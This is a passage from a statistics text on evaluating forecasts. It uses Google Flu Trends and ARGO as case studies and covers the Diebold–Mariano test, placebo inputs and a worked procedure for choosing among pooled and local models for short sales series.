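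| $R^2$ with official figures | Original: fitting period | Original: later use | Updated: fitting period | Updated: later use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 0.91 | 0.64 | 0.94 | 0.73 |
| Mid-Atlantic states | 0.79 | 0.27 | 0.77 | 0.57 |
| New York | 0.89 | 0.03 | 0.51 | 0.77 |

Even these figures can make the model look more accurate than it is. In the 2012–13 season the national $R^2$ was 0.90 because the estimates rose and fell with the official figures, even though they were far too high. Correlation doesn't measure errors of scale, so a forecaster should compare forecast errors instead.

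In *The Parable of Google Flu* (2014), David Lazer and colleagues made the missing comparison between Google's flu estimates and a baseline. Google's estimates had been too high in 100 of the 108 weeks from August 2011. Over the test period, their average absolute error was 0.486 percentage points, compared with 0.311 for a model that used only older CDC figures and the time of year. Combining the two sources reduced the error to 0.232, 25% lower than with the CDC figures alone, so the searches did contain useful information that Google's model used badly.

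Lazer and colleagues blamed both overfitting and changes to the search engine. In 2011 and 2012, Google began suggesting related searches and showing possible diagnoses to people who entered symptoms, which probably increased flu-related searches among people without flu. A regularly refitted model could have adjusted to these changes, but Google almost never refitted its model. *Some models are useful, but for how long?* (2024) found that the model's declining accuracy played a major part in its failure in 2011–12.

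*Accurate estimation of influenza epidemics using Google search data via ARGO* (Yang, Santillana and Kou, 2015) introduced a better combination, ARGO, which uses past CDC figures, including those from the same season in earlier years, and individual search terms. Each week it re-estimates the weights from the previous two years of data, with a penalty that removes most terms. The table shows root mean squared errors relative to repeating the previous week's official figure, so a value below 1 means a smaller error than that baseline's.

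| Period | Google Flu Trends | Last three CDC figures | Last three CDC figures plus Google Flu Trends | ARGO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 pandemic | 0.77 | 0.81 | 0.58 | 0.64 |
| 2010–11 | 1.11 | 0.79 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 2011–12 | 3.02 | 1.05 | 1.38 | 0.81 |
| 2012–13 | 4.45 | 1.19 | 1.28 | 0.69 |
| 2013–14 | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.31 |
| 2014–15 | 0.70 | 0.93 | 0.91 | 0.44 |

The middle columns show results for the same model with and without Google's estimates. Adding the estimates helped in three periods and hurt in three, so the conclusion of a single-season study would have depended on the season chosen. ARGO beat the baseline in every period, but it also uses seasonal information that the model in the second column lacks, so its advantage can't all be attributed to the search data.

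*Adaptive nowcasting of influenza outbreaks using Google searches* also reports that adding Google's estimates to a model based on past flu levels reduced average absolute error by 16.0% to 52.7%, depending on how much past data the model was trained on. A forecaster has to choose that amount before seeing the results.

Kandula and Shaman (2019), in *Reappraising the utility of Google Flu Trends*, ran the most realistic comparison. They used the CDC figures available at each forecast date, because the CDC revises its figures for weeks. They corrected Google's latest estimate using recent CDC figures and Google's own recent estimates, then gave it to a standard forecasting model as an extra week of data. This reduced the mean squared error of forecasts one to four weeks ahead by 20%, and forecasts improved in all five seasons and in nine of the 11 areas. In 2012–13 the correction cut the error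 of Google's estimates from 5.75 to 0.62, but a one-week forecast from CDC data alone had a lower error of 0.43.

### Testing a difference in accuracy

The Diebold–Mariano test, which Francis Diebold and Roberto Mariano published in 1995, asks whether one set of forecasts beats another by more than chance would explain. For each date, the analyst calculates the difference between the squared errors:

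$$d_t = e_{1,t}^2 - e_{2,t}^2$$

The test divides the average difference by its standard error:

$$DM = \frac{\bar d}{\sqrt{\hat V/n}}, \qquad \hat V = \hat\gamma_0 + 2\sum_{k=1}^{h-1}\hat\gamma_k$$

Here $n$ is the number of forecasts, $h$ is the number of steps ahead, $\hat\gamma_0$ is the variance of the differences and $\hat\gamma_k$ is their covariance at a lag of $k$. The covariances matter because six-month-ahead forecasts made one month apart share five months of shocks. A statistic beyond about ±2 is significant at the 5% level. Suppose the average gain over 36 one-month forecasts is 4 and the differences have a standard deviation of 15. The standard error is then 2.5 and the statistic is 1.6, so the gain could easily be luck.

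The usual threshold is wrong when one model is the other with extra inputs. If the extra inputs are useless, the two models' forecasts become almost identical as the data grow, and the statistic doesn't follow a normal distribution. Ye and colleagues instead measured the gain as a proportion of the larger model's error, multiplied it by the number of forecasts, and simulated 5,000 artificial datasets to find how large the result would be by chance. The test clearly supported using consumption to forecast income. It also gave weak support, at the 10% level, for using income to forecast inflation, but the error fell by less than 1%, which would rarely matter in practice.

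Having many series does not make up for few dates, because shared shocks reduce the effective number of series in a test just as they do when fitting a model. Suppose a retailer compares a pooled model with local models on 1,000 products over 24 months, and the differences in squared error have a correlation of 0.2 between any two products in the same month. An analyst who treats the 24,000 differences as independent will calculate a standard error 14 times too small. If the pooled model's average gain is 5% of the standard deviation of these differences, it will appear to be nearly eight standard errors from zero, when it is about half a standard error from zero.

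The simplest remedy is to average the differences across all products in each month and apply the test to the 24 monthly averages. Another is to resample by date. The analyst draws random blocks of consecutive months, keeps all the products together within each month, recalculates the average gain, and repeats this a few thousand times to see how much the gain varies. Yang and colleagues resampled ARGO's weekly errors in a similar way. They estimated that the mean squared error of the model using the last three CDC figures was 2.4 times ARGO's, with a 95% interval from 1.6 to 3.7.

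Resampling cannot show how well a forecast would do under conditions missing from the test period, so the forecaster should also report results for several separate periods. In Ye and colleagues' study, using past consumption reduced the error in forecasting unemployment by 4.5% overall. The reduction was about 1% before 2008 and 9% from 2008 onwards, so most of the benefit came from one crisis and its aftermath.

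### Placebo inputs

A placebo input is a series that resembles the proposed input but cannot contain the information that supposedly makes the proposed input useful. If placebos improve the forecasts as much as the real input does, the claimed relationship does not explain the improvement.

Shifted and simulated series can serve as placebos as well as test a correlation. The shift must be longer than the longest plausible delay. If the input behaves like a random walk, simulated random walks with steps of the same size can serve as placebos. The forecaster then reruns the whole evaluation with each placebo in place of the real input, including any search for the best lag. If 12 of 99 placebos produce at least as large a gain as the real input, the p-value is $(12+1)/(99+1)$, or 13%.

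The right shift for a placebo series depends on the alternative explanation being tested. Shifting flu searches by exactly one year keeps their peak in winter. If last year's searches improve the estimates as much as this year's, the searches are adding only seasonal information. A six-month shift would move the peak to summer and make the real searches look better than they should by comparison. Shifted copies also overlap, so simulated placebos are needed when the history is short.

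Absurd predictors can serve the same purpose. Novy-Marx (2012), in *Pseudo-Predictability in Conditional Asset Pricing Tests*, used politics, the weather, sunspots and the stars to "explain" the performance of stock market anomalies. If sunspots can pass a test, passing it is weak evidence for a more plausible predictor.

Claims about grouping need a different placebo test. A retailer who finds that separate models for groups of similar products beat one global model should also try random groups of the same sizes. The gain may not come from the similarity, since random groups also improved forecasts of the M4 monthly series.

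### Thirty series of 40 observations

Suppose a forecaster has 40 months of sales from each of 30 related shops and wants to forecast one month ahead. The series are too short for tests to settle every choice, so the procedure relies on theory for the rest.

1. Write down a short list of models before seeing any test results. A reasonable list is the last value, the same month last year, a local autoregression with one lag, a pooled version of it, and a partially pooled version.

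2. Use logarithms if sales grow in percentage terms, and normally take changes, since a unit-root test can settle little with 40 observations. Scale each shop's changes by their standard deviation in the training data. If theory fixes a long-run relationship in advance, such as equal prices for the same product, include the gap as an input.

3. Expect pooling to help a little. Estimating a constant and one carry-over coefficient from 39 changes adds about 5% to a local model's mean squared error. If the shops' errors have a correlation of 0.3, pooling reduces this to about 1%. The most it can save is therefore about 4%, minus the cost of any real differences between shops. Partial pooling is the sensible starting point because it limits that cost.

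4. Don't search for pairs of shops in which one predicts the other. There are 870 directed pairs, and checking three lags of each would produce about 130 false relationships at the 5% level. Allow one or two inputs chosen for a reason, such as the average of last month's changes across all the shops, and give them shared coefficients.

5. Forecast months 25 to 40 with a moving origin, repeating every transformation and estimate at each step. Average the differences in squared error across shops, which leaves 16 monthly figures for each comparison. Report months 25 to 32 and 33 to 40 separately.

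6. Run any extra input against at least 99 simulated placebos.

A real gain may not be statistically significant. If the monthly averages vary with a standard deviation of 10%, 16 months give a standard error of 2.5%, and a true gain of 4% would be significant at the 5% level only a little more than a third of the time. The early forecasts also exaggerate the benefit of pooling, because a local model fitted to 24 months is less accurate than one fitted to 40. The test is therefore most useful for catching a model that is clearly failing.

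| Result over months 25 to 40 | Forecast to use |
|---|---|
| No model beats the better baseline | That baseline |
| The partially pooled model beats the baseline and is about as good as the local models, or better | Partially pooled model |
| Local models are clearly better in both halves | Local models |
| An extra input helps in both halves and beats at least 95% of the placebos | Chosen model plus that input, with its coefficient shrunk towards zero |
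| An extra input helps in only one half, or does no better than the placebos | Chosen model without that input |

The forecaster then refits the chosen model to all 40 months and keeps recording its forecasts alongside the baseline's. Each new month adds a date to the comparison, and these are the only forecasts that nobody could have adjusted after seeing the outcome. If the model is less accurate than the baseline for several months, the forecaster should refit it or return to the baseline, as Google could have done in 2011.
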